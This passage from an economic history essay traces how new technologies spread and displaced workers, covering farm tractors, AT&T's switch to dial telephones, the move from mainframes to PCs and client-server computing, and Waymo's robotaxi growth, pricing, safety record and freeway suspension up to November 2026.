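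A 10 percent increase in cropland per farm raised the odds that a farm had a tractor by about 8 percent, and tractors in turn led to larger farms. But farms grew too slowly for their size to explain much of the spread of tractors. The logarithm of cropland per farm rose by 0.425 between 1920 and 1960. Multiplied by the estimated effect of 0.796, that accounts for 0.34, or 8 percent, of the 4.26 rise in the log odds of having a tractor. Cheaper tractors and fuel relative to wages explain another 22 percent, though neither of the two estimates behind that figure is precise enough on its own to rule out no effect.

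The other 70 percent comes from whatever changed in all states at once. Olmstead and Rhode think much of it was improvement in the tractor, which their data did not measure. Their explanation is consistent with the large role of quality in Manuelli and Seshadri's experiments, but it is an interpretation of an unexplained remainder, which could also include better information or easier credit.

### Cotton and tenancy in the South

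The South lagged far behind the Midwest, as Olmstead and Rhode's census figures show.

| Share of farms with a tractor | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 | 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West North Central (Kansas to Minnesota) | 8.4% | 26.5% | 44.7% | 71.8% | 88.0% |
| East North Central (Illinois to Ohio) | 5.1% | 24.7% | 39.9% | 69.4% | 88.8% |
| West South Central (including Texas and Oklahoma) | 1.8% | 5.7% | 14.9% | 38.4% | 62.7% |
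| East South Central (including Alabama and Mississippi) | 0.5% | 2.1% | 3.6% | 18.8% | 47.2% |

Whatley (1985), in *A History of Mechanization in the Cotton South*, blames the slow adoption of tractors there on the annual contracts under which plantation families worked. Cotton needed many workers at harvest because no practical picking machine existed until after the Second World War. Suppose a plantation needs twenty workers in spring and forty at harvest. A tractor that cuts the spring need to five saves almost nothing if the landlord has already hired forty workers for the whole year. Whatley (1987), in *Southern Agrarian Labor Contracts as Impediments to Cotton Mechanization*, argues that the structure of the southern economy encouraged landlords to use these contracts. Wage workers were scarce at harvest away from the cities, and a family with a share in the crop was less likely to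 leave.

Evidence from Texas and Oklahoma supports this explanation. Cotton farmers there also had to pick by hand, but they could hire migrant workers for the harvest, so a tractor saved them wages in spring. They began to mechanise the earlier stages of cotton growing in the late 1920s, well before the mechanical picker was ready.

Elsewhere in the South, it is harder to tell whether tenancy kept tractors out or tractors reduced tenancy. Whatley found fewer farms large enough for a tractor where share tenancy was common. Fishback and colleagues describe the economist Lee Alston's contrary argument that tractors made wage workers easier to supervise and so gave landlords less reason to use tenants. Heinicke and Grove conclude that southern social institutions did little to hold back the later cotton picker. Some of the lag also arose because many southern farms had a single mule, and the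 first general-purpose tractor small and cheap enough to replace one went on sale only in 1934. White credits that model with starting the tractor's spread in the South.

### Cheaper horses and feed

Olmstead and Rhode add that tractors contributed to the fall in horse prices after 1915, so farmers who had not yet bought a tractor could buy horses for less. Tractors also reduced demand for feed and freed land for other crops, which lowered crop prices generally. Horses and feed sold in national markets, so the spread of tractors on the Great Plains made it cheaper to keep a mule in Alabama. Caterpillar dealers in California took horses as trade-ins and shipped them to the South to reduce the local supply.

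This also explains why studies found so little difference in cost between horses and tractors. The number of horses could not fall overnight, so their price fell until someone found it worthwhile to keep them. Similar costs in the 1920s therefore do not show that the tractor was only slightly better than the horse in the long run.

Manuelli and Seshadri fixed horse prices at their 1910 level in the model and found that this hardly changed the number of tractors. The price of the animal was too small a part of the cost of using horses. Suppose a horse costs $150, works for twelve years and eats $60 of feed a year. The purchase comes to $12.50 a year before interest, so halving the horse's price saves the farmer about $6 a year, while halving the price of feed saves $30.

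The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Manuelli and Seshadri changed only the price of the animal, but Olmstead and Rhode's argument also covers feed, which cost more. With an elasticity as high as 5.46, even a moderate fall in the full cost of horse work should have slowed the switch noticeably. Manuelli and Seshadri report no experiment with feed prices, however. Their model also treats the country as a single farm, while Olmstead and Rhode are partly explaining why the South lagged behind the Plains. Olmstead and Rhode do not estimate how many years the cheaper horses added. The delay was probably real and largest in the South, but its length is unknown.

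### Whether the switch was too slow

Manuelli and Seshadri conclude that farmers who always chose the cheapest method would have switched to tractors at about the same pace, so the switch was not slow. They take each year's wages, prices and available tractors as given. An Iowa farmer who kept his five horses in 1922 was probably right, and so was one who refused a tractor because the loan would fall due before the tractor had paid for itself. Even if all these choices were sensible, the country could still have gained from having a versatile tractor or longer loans ten years earlier.

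Gross infers that the failure lay with manufacturers, which spent too little on making tractors versatile. A company that developed a general-purpose tractor paid the whole cost, but much of the benefit went to farmers and to other companies that made implements for it. Rivals could also copy the design within a few years, as Deere did. International Harvester's executives may therefore have acted reasonably for their shareholders when they voted to stop the Farmall, even though stopping it would have been bad for the country. The history Gross cites is consistent with his inference, but it does not show that more money would have produced the Farmall sooner, since the engineers did not know how to begin.

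Steckel and White estimate in *Engines of Growth* that farm mechanisation had raised American GDP by more than 8 percent by 1954. Gross calculates that faster adoption in corn country alone would have saved 111 million hours of work in 1930, equal to 10.2 percent of hired labour on Midwestern farms. He values those hours at about $83 million in the money of the time, using wages in manufacturing and wholesale trade. This assumes that the displaced workers would have found jobs in those industries, which many probably would not have done during the Depression.

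## Telephone operators and office computers, 1920 to 2005

AT&T decided when to automate telephone switching for most of the United States, whereas farmers each decided for themselves when to buy a tractor. AT&T made its own equipment, could raise capital easily and had been testing automatic switches since the early 1900s, yet 59 years passed between its first dial exchange and the replacement of its last manual one. Companies that moved their work from large computers to small ones in the 1990s faced some of the same obstacles.

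### Why AT&T took until 1978

Before dial telephones, a caller asked an operator for a number, and she plugged a wire into a switchboard to join the two lines. In a large city, most calls needed two operators, one to take the request and one to ring the destination. An operator who took requests could handle 200 to 300 calls an hour at busy times. She also timed the calls and wrote billing tickets.

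Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical switch in 1889. Each turn of the caller's dial sent electrical pulses that moved selectors at the exchange until they joined the two lines. A few small telephone companies bought the equipment, but AT&T tested it in the early 1900s and found it no cheaper or better than operators. In 1917 its engineers began recommending dial for large cities, where they expected it to cut the number of operators by 70 to 80 percent. The first AT&T dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial served 32 percent of the company's telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, closed in June 1978.

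The rise from 32 to 60 percent in ten years implies a 10-90 lag of about 38 years. But a single curve fits poorly, because dial spread faster than this in the 1920s and more slowly during the Depression. Wartime limits on copper then halted almost all new installations. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, consider both interruptions too short to explain the delay. They looked for other causes in company archives, newspapers and census records, and they explain the thirty years before 1919 differently from the sixty years after.

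For the early period they emphasise that many other parts of the business depended on the operators. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name and then a four-digit number, but they could not enter a name on a dial that had only digits, so AT&T printed letters beside the digits to let them dial the start of the name. It also had to distribute new handsets and directories, find another way to record calls for billing, teach customers to dial and persuade regulators to accept new prices. Some exchanges needed a new building. Preparing an exchange typically took two to three years, although the cutover, when engineers moved the wires from the switchboard to the machine, took only minutes.

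Feigenbaum and Gross describe the problem with a model of a firm that carries out several activities. Each activity combines a task of its own with one task that all the activities share, which at AT&T was switching. The unit cost of activity *i* is

cost = 1 − ½α(γ₀ + γᵢ) − β × match

Here γ₀ is 1 if the firm has automated the shared task and 0 otherwise, and γᵢ is the same for the activity's own task. The saving from automating both tasks is α, and the benefit of using the same kind of technology for both is β. The variable "match" is 1 if the firm uses the same kind for both and 0 otherwise.

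Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. Each activity costs 0.80 when all the work is done by hand. Automating only the shared task raises the cost to 0.85, because the firm saves 0.15 but loses the 0.2 benefit of matching. If the firm automates everything, the cost falls to 0.50, but it must pay for machines in every activity. The firm would therefore be right to refuse a free switching machine unless it could also change the rest of the business.

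The value of matching is an assumption in the model, so evidence for it has to come from elsewhere. In census records, the number of operators in a typical smaller city fell by nearly half after a cutover, and total telephone employment fell by about 30 percent. The companies employed more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers, and fewer electricians. These changes suggest a wider reorganisation but do not show how much of the thirty-year wait it caused, because AT&T also found in tests that the early machines were not good enough.

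After 1919 the main obstacle to dial was market size. A network with N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, so a town with 1,000 subscribers has about half a million and one with 10,000 has about 50 million. If the cost of manual switching grows in proportion to possible connections, as Feigenbaum and Gross assume, dial would save ten times as much per subscriber in the larger town. This probably overstates the difference, because nobody calls every other subscriber, but large cities did need more operators for each call.

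The order of the cutovers fits this explanation. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 79 percent of cities ranked 51 to 100, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 percent of the rest. The difficulty of hiring young women in a city had no detectable effect on the order. In 1940 more than two-fifths of Americans still lived in rural areas, where exchanges were small, so AT&T had many places left to convert.

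Considerations other than size also mattered. Some of Strowger's earliest customers were small rural exchanges, which could not easily provide an operator around the clock. Managers of AT&T's regional companies also chose when to change to dial. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed in 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, changed in 1939.

AT&T's position as a regulated monopoly could also have slowed it down. Regulators limited its return on capital, which can weaken the incentive to cut costs. But the rules also let the company justify higher rates by pointing to new equipment, and it often raised prices after a cutover. The state telephone monopolies in Britain and Australia took just as long. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. In Australia, the dates were 1912 and 1991. Because both were monopolies, the comparison does not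 show what competing companies would have done. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that competition would have slowed the change because each company would have had fewer customers to spread the cost over.

### What happened to the operators

Price (2019) points out in *Goodbye, Operator* that the women at the switchboards kept their jobs for decades after the technology arrived. Census counts in *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross 2024) show that the number of operators was still rising ten years after AT&T began installing dial. The third column is calculated from the shares Feigenbaum and Gross report.

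| Year | Operators in the telephone industry | Of these, white American-born women aged 16 to 25 | Operators in other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 52,000 | 2,400 |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 92,000 | 5,700 |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 108,000 | 22,800 |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 42,000 | 41,200 |

Between 1930 and 1940 the total number of operators, including those at the private switchboards of hotels, hospitals and other firms, fell by only 5 percent. The telephone network had grown, and companies still needed people for long-distance calls, information and emergencies. But among the young women AT&T usually hired, the number of operators fell by about 60 percent, while the number of other operators in the telephone industry rose by almost half.

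Feigenbaum and Gross dated the cutovers from AT&T records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to separate the effect of dial from the Depression and other changes. They compared 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which changed to dial by 1940. Cities of this size usually switched all at once, so each census can be clearly placed before or after a city's cutover. The number of young operators fell immediately after a cutover, by 50 to 80 percent.

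Young women who reached working age after their city switched to dial were about as likely to have a job as those in cities without dial. The estimated effect on their employment rate was +0.03 percentage points, while the share working as operators fell by 0.66 points. The margin of error on the employment estimate is about 0.8 points either way, so employment could have fallen by as much as operator jobs did. Among young women who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists, stenographers or secretaries rose by 0.5. Those under 21 were more likely to end up in the restaurant jobs, which paid less.

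Feigenbaum and Gross infer that other employers took on so many young women because they found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Most of the additional secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, as when a doctor's office hires its first stenographer. Telephone prices did not fall, and a business saved less than an hour and a half a year per telephone, so cheaper or faster calls cannot explain the new jobs. They detected no fall in wages, although their data could not rule out a change of 10 percent. But in cities where the Depression began most severely, young women's employment fell after a cutover.

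Women who were already operators fared worse than those who came after them. Most women changed their surnames when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch to trace about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared each operator, where possible, with working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhood.

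Ten years later, operators whose city had switched to dial were 8 percentage points (about a third) less likely to be telephone company operators than those whose city had not. Women who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than those they would otherwise have reached. This figure is based on the typical pay of each occupation, because the census did not ask about wages until 1940.

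The losses would probably have been greater if operators had usually stayed for life. Turnover was as high as 40 percent a year, according to AT&T memos. At that rate, a company that hired no permanent replacements for two years before a cutover would have lost 64 percent of its operators without dismissing anyone. Exchanges still needed a full staff until the day of the cutover, so they used temporary operators in the final months. The number of farm horses fell in much the same way before the Second World War, mostly because farmers bred fewer of them.

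### Mainframes and co-invention

Large organisations began using mainframes, the big central computers that ran payrolls and accounts, in the 1950s and 1960s. Smaller machines followed. Intel released its first microprocessor in 1971, and IBM released its personal computer (PC) in 1981. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, computers rose from almost nothing in 1975 to more than 27 percent of American business investment in equipment in 1996, adjusted for falling prices. Census Bureau surveys found that about a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, nearly half in 1993 and about 55 percent in 2003.

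The stock of business equipment in use changed more slowly than purchases of new equipment. David and Wright report that computing equipment supplied at most 1.5 percent of the services of all business equipment in 1979, 13.8 percent in 1990 and 18.4 percent in 1992. Greenstein's *Did Computer Technology Diffuse Quickly?* found that between 1968 and 1983 the average mainframe in use was never more than six or seven years behind the best available, so old hardware was not the main cause of the delay.

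Users who already had a good mainframe were slow to give it up. By the late 1980s computer makers were offering a cheaper alternative called client-server computing. In a mainframe payroll system, a clerk typed at a simple terminal and the central machine did all the work. In a client-server system, a PC on the clerk's desk (the client) handled typing and display, then sent the finished record over a network to a more powerful machine (the server) that kept the database. Engineers expected companies to switch fairly quickly, and the older computer makers lost sales, profits and market value as the threat became clear.

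Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, found that smaller computers replaced mainframes slowly. Mainframes' share of all American computing outside PCs had been falling since 1970, but they still dominated the data centres of large organisations throughout the 1980s. In the early 1990s, when the computer industry's press was announcing the death of the mainframe, these centres added smaller machines rapidly. Their total mainframe capacity still grew until at least 1994, though more slowly than before.

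Bresnahan and Greenstein blame the cost of what they call co-invention, the experimenting and adapting that users must do before a technology is valuable to them. Each large system had its own rules for who could see which records, programs written for one firm's way of paying staff or tracking stock, and employees who knew how to keep it running. A company that bought servers had to rebuild all this, and often to change who did which job.

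Hardware also accounted for only a fifth to a quarter of the typical central computing budget. If new machines cost half as much as a mainframe, a company would save 10 to 12.5 percent of that budget and might spend far more rewriting its programs.

To test this explanation, Bresnahan and Greenstein used surveys covering more than half of the large computing users in the United States, and followed each site from its first trials of client-server to the removal of its last mainframe. The surveys did not record co-invention costs, so they inferred them from other features of each site. Sites with complex or unusual applications moved more slowly. The results did not support several popular explanations, including that computer makers had locked their customers in or that computing departments had obstructed the change. Waiting also made sense while client-server software was immature, and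 *The Competitive Crash in Large-Scale Commercial Computing* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1994) had found that many buyers did wait.

AT&T had faced similar work, but it could learn from one exchange and repeat the procedure at the next, while companies with mainframes each had to solve much of the problem themselves. Bresnahan told Stanford News in 1996 that people would take longer to find the most productive uses of computers than they had with electric motors, because office work varies more than factory work. He said that making airplanes had more in common with making bicycles than the retailer Wal-Mart had with Stanford University.

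Replacement was quick where a new machine required little co-invention. In the 1970s many offices bought dedicated word processors, computers that could only produce documents. David and Wright report that PCs displaced them within a few years in the mid-1980s because a PC could run new software as it appeared and use the same printers. The typist's work stayed much the same. At first, many companies used their PCs as mainframe terminals, much as factory owners had used early electric motors to turn the old shafts.

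### Typists, secretaries and bookkeepers

In the 1950s and 1960s, many Americans feared that mainframes would replace office workers. Ensmenger (2010) writes that this generally did not happen on a large scale, except in a few occupations. Office work had been growing for decades. The share of American women working outside farming who had white-collar jobs rose from about 20 percent in 1900 to nearly 50 percent in 1950.

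The number of secretaries fell after PCs became common. The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official employment figures, counted about 3.9 million secretaries in 1983 and 2.6 million in 2000, a fall of a third. Their share of all workers halved, from about 3.9 to 1.9 percent. The number of typists, about 900,000 in 1983, also fell. Some of the fall in secretaries may reflect new job titles. Later counts are not comparable because the survey changed its occupational categories in 2003.

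Word processors had been on sale since the 1970s, a decade or more before secretarial jobs began to decline. This was partly because secretaries did more than type, and partly because easier typing led people to produce more documents. David and Wright note that PCs created tasks such as desktop publishing and presentation graphics, which made reports look better but did little to change how offices organised their work.

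Bookkeepers lasted even longer. Large companies had put their accounts on mainframes by the 1960s, and spreadsheet programs for small computers arrived in 1979. The survey still counted nearly 2 million bookkeepers and accounting clerks in 1983 and about 1.7 million in 2000, a fall of 13 percent. Many small firms had no mainframe, and people still had to enter figures and correct errors. These counts combine the effect of software with that of growth in the number of businesses, which raised demand for bookkeepers.

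### Solow's paradox and the surge of 1995 to 2004

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Output per hour in American business had grown about 1.5 percent a year since the early 1970s, much more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s. The remark became known as the Solow paradox, and it prompted David's comparison of the computer with the dynamo.

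Computers added little to economic growth at first partly because they earned a small share of national income. A type of equipment contributes roughly its share of national income multiplied by the growth rate of its services. If computers earn 0.5 percent of national income and their services grow by 20 percent a year, they add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, which is hard to notice. If they earn 2 percent and their services grow by 25 percent, they add half a point. David and Wright estimate that by the late 1980s computers had spread through the economy about as far as electric motors had spread through factories at the start of the twentieth century. They also argue that the statistics missed some benefits, such as being able to book flights by telephone at any hour.

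Productivity growth then rose to between 2.5 and 3 percent a year from about 1995 to 2004. The price of computing power had begun to fall faster. *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age* (Issues in Science and Technology) reports that chip makers moved from a three-year to a two-year product cycle in 1994 and 1995, and that the price of microprocessors of a given performance began to drop by more than 90 percent a year. Companies bought more computers, and many had already had years to adapt their work to them. After 2004 growth fell back to about 1.5 percent. By then, the extra 1 to 1.5 points a year had raised output per hour some 9 to 14 percent above the old trend.

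In 2021 Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed an explanation called the productivity J-curve, which Feigenbaum and Gross summarise as the standard answer to Solow. Much of the complementary investment in a general-purpose technology, such as training and new procedures, is not counted as output in the statistics, so productivity seems to fall while companies are making it. Later the statistics include the extra goods but not the training and procedures that helped produce them, so productivity seems to rise more than it has.

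Suppose a firm makes 100 units of goods a year. For four years its staff spend 5 percent of their time designing new procedures, which bring no benefit until they are finished. The procedures therefore cost 20 units. Afterwards the same staff and machines make 110 units a year. If the procedures are treated like a machine whose wear and financing cost 15 percent of its price each year, they cost 3 units a year, and the true gain is about 7.

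| Period | Goods made | Procedures built | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| During the four years | 95 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Afterwards | 110 | 0 | 110 | 107 |

A statistician who counted only the goods would report a fall of 5 percent, then a rise of almost 16 percent from the low point. Plotted over time, these figures trace a J.

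Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity was about 16 percent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed, because of unmeasured investment connected with computers and software. They inferred the size of this investment from how much more investors paid for companies than their recorded assets were worth. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that this difference reflects useful procedures and skills rather than, for example, market power or excessive optimism.

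Robert Gordon, an economist who has studied American growth from the nineteenth century onward, thinks the gains were modest. According to Jovanovic and Rousseau, he argued in 2000 that information technology did not measure up to electricity. In later work he treated the surge as a single wave, in which offices replaced paper files, typewriters and printed catalogues with networked computers and then had little left to gain. Jovanovic and Rousseau disagreed, and expected growth in the first half of the twenty-first century to exceed that of the 1950s and 1960s because computers were still spreading and their prices were still falling.

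Growth in the first two decades of the century was much closer to what Gordon expected. This does not refute the J-curve, which predicts that unmeasured investment will delay the recorded gains but does not predict their size. *Prospects for an Information-Technology-Led Productivity Surge* argues that lasting growth requires a series of new information technologies, each with its own period of adoption and further invention. That would reconcile the two views, because the networked office could then have raised growth late, as the J-curve implies, and for only nine years.

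## Driverless taxis, 2009 to 2026

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, are one of the clearest cases so far of AI replacing people in a job that needs physical equipment. Offices could swap word processors for PCs with little other change, but a company that replaces taxi drivers has to buy, store and repair a fleet of cars, just as hauliers had to buy motor trucks before they could give up horses. Most available figures are for Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

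### From Google's project to half a million rides a week

Self-driving cars existed more than two decades before Google started its project in 2009. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed one on a freeway outside Munich. He thinks people began to take the idea seriously in 2007, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for such cars in a mock town. Brooks rode in one of Google's cars on a California highway in 2012.

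Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, according to Sacra's investment research note *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*. In San Francisco, Waymo launched in August 2021, California gave full approval to driverless taxi services in August 2023, and Waymo let all residents ride from June 2024. Measured to the Phoenix opening, the gap between invention and innovation was 33 years counting from the Munich car, or 11 counting from Google's project. Grübler's typical range is 15 to 40 years.

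Ridership then grew quickly. Waymo provided 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 100,000 that August (Silicon UK, *Waymo Doubles Weekly Paid Robotaxi Trips Since May*). By June 2025 it provided more than 250,000 (The Star, *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US*, 2025), and in November 2026 more than half a million (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). The first of these doublings took three months and the last about a year. Early in 2026 Waymo expected to pass a million rides a week by the end of the year, according to Quartz, but with six weeks left it was providing little more than half that.

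State records show the slowdown in more detail. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, 50 percent more than a year earlier. But the weekly rate, about 357,000, was only 8 percent above April's.

Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet. *Waymo leads AI robotaxi market with 500K weekly rides*, from the news aggregator PulseAugur, gives more than 3,700 cars in June 2026. This is a weak source, but the number is plausible, since it implies about 19 rides per car per day.

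### Waymo's share of rides

Waymo gives more rides in San Francisco than anywhere else. The data company YipitData estimates that Waymo's share of the value of ride-hailing bookings there rose from zero in August 2023 to 27 percent in April 2025, according to figures reproduced by the investment firm BOND. The estimates cover only rides that start and end inside Waymo's operating area, so they exclude trips to the airport, according to the blogger Brandon Donnelly.

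YipitData's estimates for June 2026 are lower, at 15 percent in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 percent in Phoenix. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* on a Russian technology site, warns that Waymo's service area has changed over time, so the percentages cover different territory. The drop from 27 to 15 percent is therefore poor evidence that riders went back to Uber and Lyft.

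A forecast based on Waymo's early growth would have been far too high. Using card payments, Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* puts Waymo at about 1 percent of San Francisco's ride-hailing spending in August 2023 and 14 percent in January 2025. A logistic curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 100 percent, has a 10-90 lag of just over two years and reaches about 72 percent in June 2026. YipitData's estimate for that month was 15 percent. Earnest and YipitData measure share differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

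Robotaxis are rare outside a few cities. They made up less than 0.5 percent of Uber's trips in August 2026, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Uber’s CEO Says the Waymo Partnership Is Still Strong*. Even in Los Angeles County, a spring 2026 survey by the USC Schaeffer Center found that 5 percent of residents had used a driverless service in the past year, and 28 percent had used one with a driver.

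### What forecasters expected

In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. The public waited eight years in Phoenix and almost twelve in San Francisco. In 2019 Tesla's head, Elon Musk, predicted that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. In June 2025 Tesla was still preparing to launch its first service, in Austin, The Star reported.

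Seba and Arbib forecast in 2017 that fleets of driverless electric cars would supply 95 percent of American passenger miles by 2030, within ten years of regulatory approval. Waymo's rides in California average 4.25 miles. If its rides elsewhere are as long, its passengers travel about 110 million miles a year. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share is roughly one mile in 30,000. Counting the ten years from California's approval in 2023 would move the deadline only to 2033.

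Recent forecasts are more modest, but they disagree. S&P Global, a financial data company, expects robotaxis to provide about 10 percent of American ride-hailing trips by 2030 and as many trips as human drivers around 2041. If robotaxis eventually take the whole market, that implies a 10-90 lag of 22 years. A Morningstar analyst quoted by KQED puts robotaxis at under 1 percent of trips now and about half of ride-hailing in the United States and Canada in ten years, which implies a lag of less than ten years. Both forecasts cover only ride-hailing, a small part of all driving. The law professors Walker Smith and Wansley (2026) answer "maybe" to the separate question of whether robotaxis will replace the private car.

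Brooks expects the wider change to be slow. He argues that software typically takes twenty years or more to spread, that hardware takes longer, and that technologies that reshaped the world's economy took over fifty years of continuous deployment. He supports this with examples rather than counts, and some large changes were faster. Tractors, for instance, went from a tenth to nine-tenths of American farm power in about 32 years.

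### Causes of the delay

For the first decade, the main obstacle was that the cars could not drive well enough. Before Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, launched a service, The Information reported that the company had calculated its prototypes to be 10 to 20 times less safe than typical American drivers. Companies had plenty of money. Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi* estimates that they spent over $30 billion on driverless cars between 2015 and 2022, a wave of investment that ended with the closure or sale of Cruise, Argo AI and Uber's own unit.

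Permits explain less of the delay than the California dates suggest. Arizona had lighter rules, and anyone in Phoenix could ride from 2020, but in May 2024 Waymo was still giving only 50,000 rides a week across all its cities. In California, passengers travelled less than half a million miles a month until mid-2024, almost a year after the approval, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*. They travelled nearly 5 million miles in September 2025. If permits had been the main obstacle, ridership should have jumped sooner in both places.

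Permits matter more now that the cars can drive themselves. In mid-August 2026 California approved Waymo's expansion from five counties to eighteen, and about two weeks later Waymo opened in San Diego, Tampa and Denver on the same day. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* lists several rivals that lacked at least one of the permits needed to charge for driverless rides in the state.

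Mapping probably adds months per city. Waymo maps a new area in detail and tests there with staff behind the wheel before it carries passengers. It announced its expansion to Tampa in November 2025 and opened there on 1 September 2026, so preparation, including mapping, took a little over nine months. Waymo can also prepare several cities at once. By September it served 13 metropolitan areas, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026).

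Vehicle supply will be a much larger constraint if robotaxis replace most drivers. Sacra puts the price of a robotaxi at $50,000 to $175,000 and Uber's worldwide volume at about 300 million rides a week. At Waymo's rate of about 135 rides per car per week, replacing all of Uber's drivers would take 2.2 million cars, which would cost $110 billion to $390 billion. A fleet of 3,700 that doubled every year would need more than nine years to reach that size. Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs forecast in 2025 that the United States would have around 35,000 robotaxis in 2030.

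In California, however, Waymo seems to have been short of riders in the summer of 2026. Its cars drove 18 percent more miles in the third quarter than in the second, but rides fell by 3 percent. The share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41.1 to 47.9 percent. Hubbard suggests that the fleet had grown faster than demand, that cars were moving into position for new areas, or that they were poorly distributed while freeway service was returning.

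Empty miles raise the cost of each ride, and robotaxis were not yet cheap. Waymo's average fare in the Bay Area was $19.69, compared with $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Waymo Narrows Price Gap With Uber and Lyft*. S&P projects that robotaxis will eventually cost over 60 percent less than a ride with a human driver, which would be less than $1.30 a mile based on Quartz's median of $3.25 for human-driven rides. Until fares fall a good deal, Waymo has to attract riders mainly by offering a better ride.

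### The effect on drivers

No public data combine drivers' trips, hours and net pay for the areas Waymo serves, so nobody can yet calculate how many jobs it has eliminated. Official figures show that employment at San Francisco's taxi and limousine firms grew by 7 percent and total pay by 14 percent in 2024, the year Waymo opened to everyone there. These figures probably leave out most Uber and Lyft drivers, who work as contractors.

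Gridwise, a company that tracks ride-hailing drivers' earnings, compared five robotaxi cities (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco) with the whole country (Gridwise, 2026). From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, drivers' trips per hour fell 5.3 percent in those cities and 2.6 percent nationwide. Hourly base pay fell in Austin, Los Angeles and San Francisco, although pay per trip rose in most of the five cities.

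Gridwise's later data, in *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, show that Uber and Lyft absorbed some of the pressure in San Francisco by taking lower fees. Their median fee there fell from 19.0 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 10.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Riders still paid a median of $16.95, and drivers earned 16 percent more per quarter. Fee rates rose in the rest of the country. Drivers did worse in Los Angeles, where the fee rate fell by only 3.3 percent and they have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026).

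Gridwise says it cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these markets. If competition from Waymo caused the fee cuts, they resemble the fall in horse and feed prices that helped farmers keep using horses after tractors arrived. Uber and Lyft cannot keep cutting fees for long, because their median fee in San Francisco is down to $1.64 a trip.

Robotaxis have also created some new demand. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) followed established Uber users from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Those who took up Waymo made 11 percent more ride-hailing trips in total, and their Uber trips fell at nearly the same rate as those of people who never tried Waymo. The sample had only 268 Waymo users, all unusually heavy riders, so it is weak evidence about the wider market.

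Some of the driver's work has moved to other people. Kaplan, a researcher quoted in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025), lists remote operation, customer support, fleet maintenance and incident coordination. Waymo's remote staff helped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per hundred rides. Stops for help grew with miles driven, including miles without passengers, so cars did not yet need less help per mile.

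### The safety record and permission to expand

Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found that its cars were in 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or worse. In California, Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter of 2026, counting any contact however slight. That was the lowest rate in the seven quarters on record.

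There is less evidence on deaths. Human drivers nationally average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would have had about three over the same distance. Such a small number varies a lot by chance. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo also keeps changing its software and cars, so results from older miles may not apply to the current system.

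On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of them had entered a construction closure on Route 101, and in a separate incident one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. There were no injuries or collisions. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, affecting five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo had first paused these rides in May after similar incidents. It made corrections and gradually restored the service from late July, but according to the DMV its cars kept entering active construction zones.

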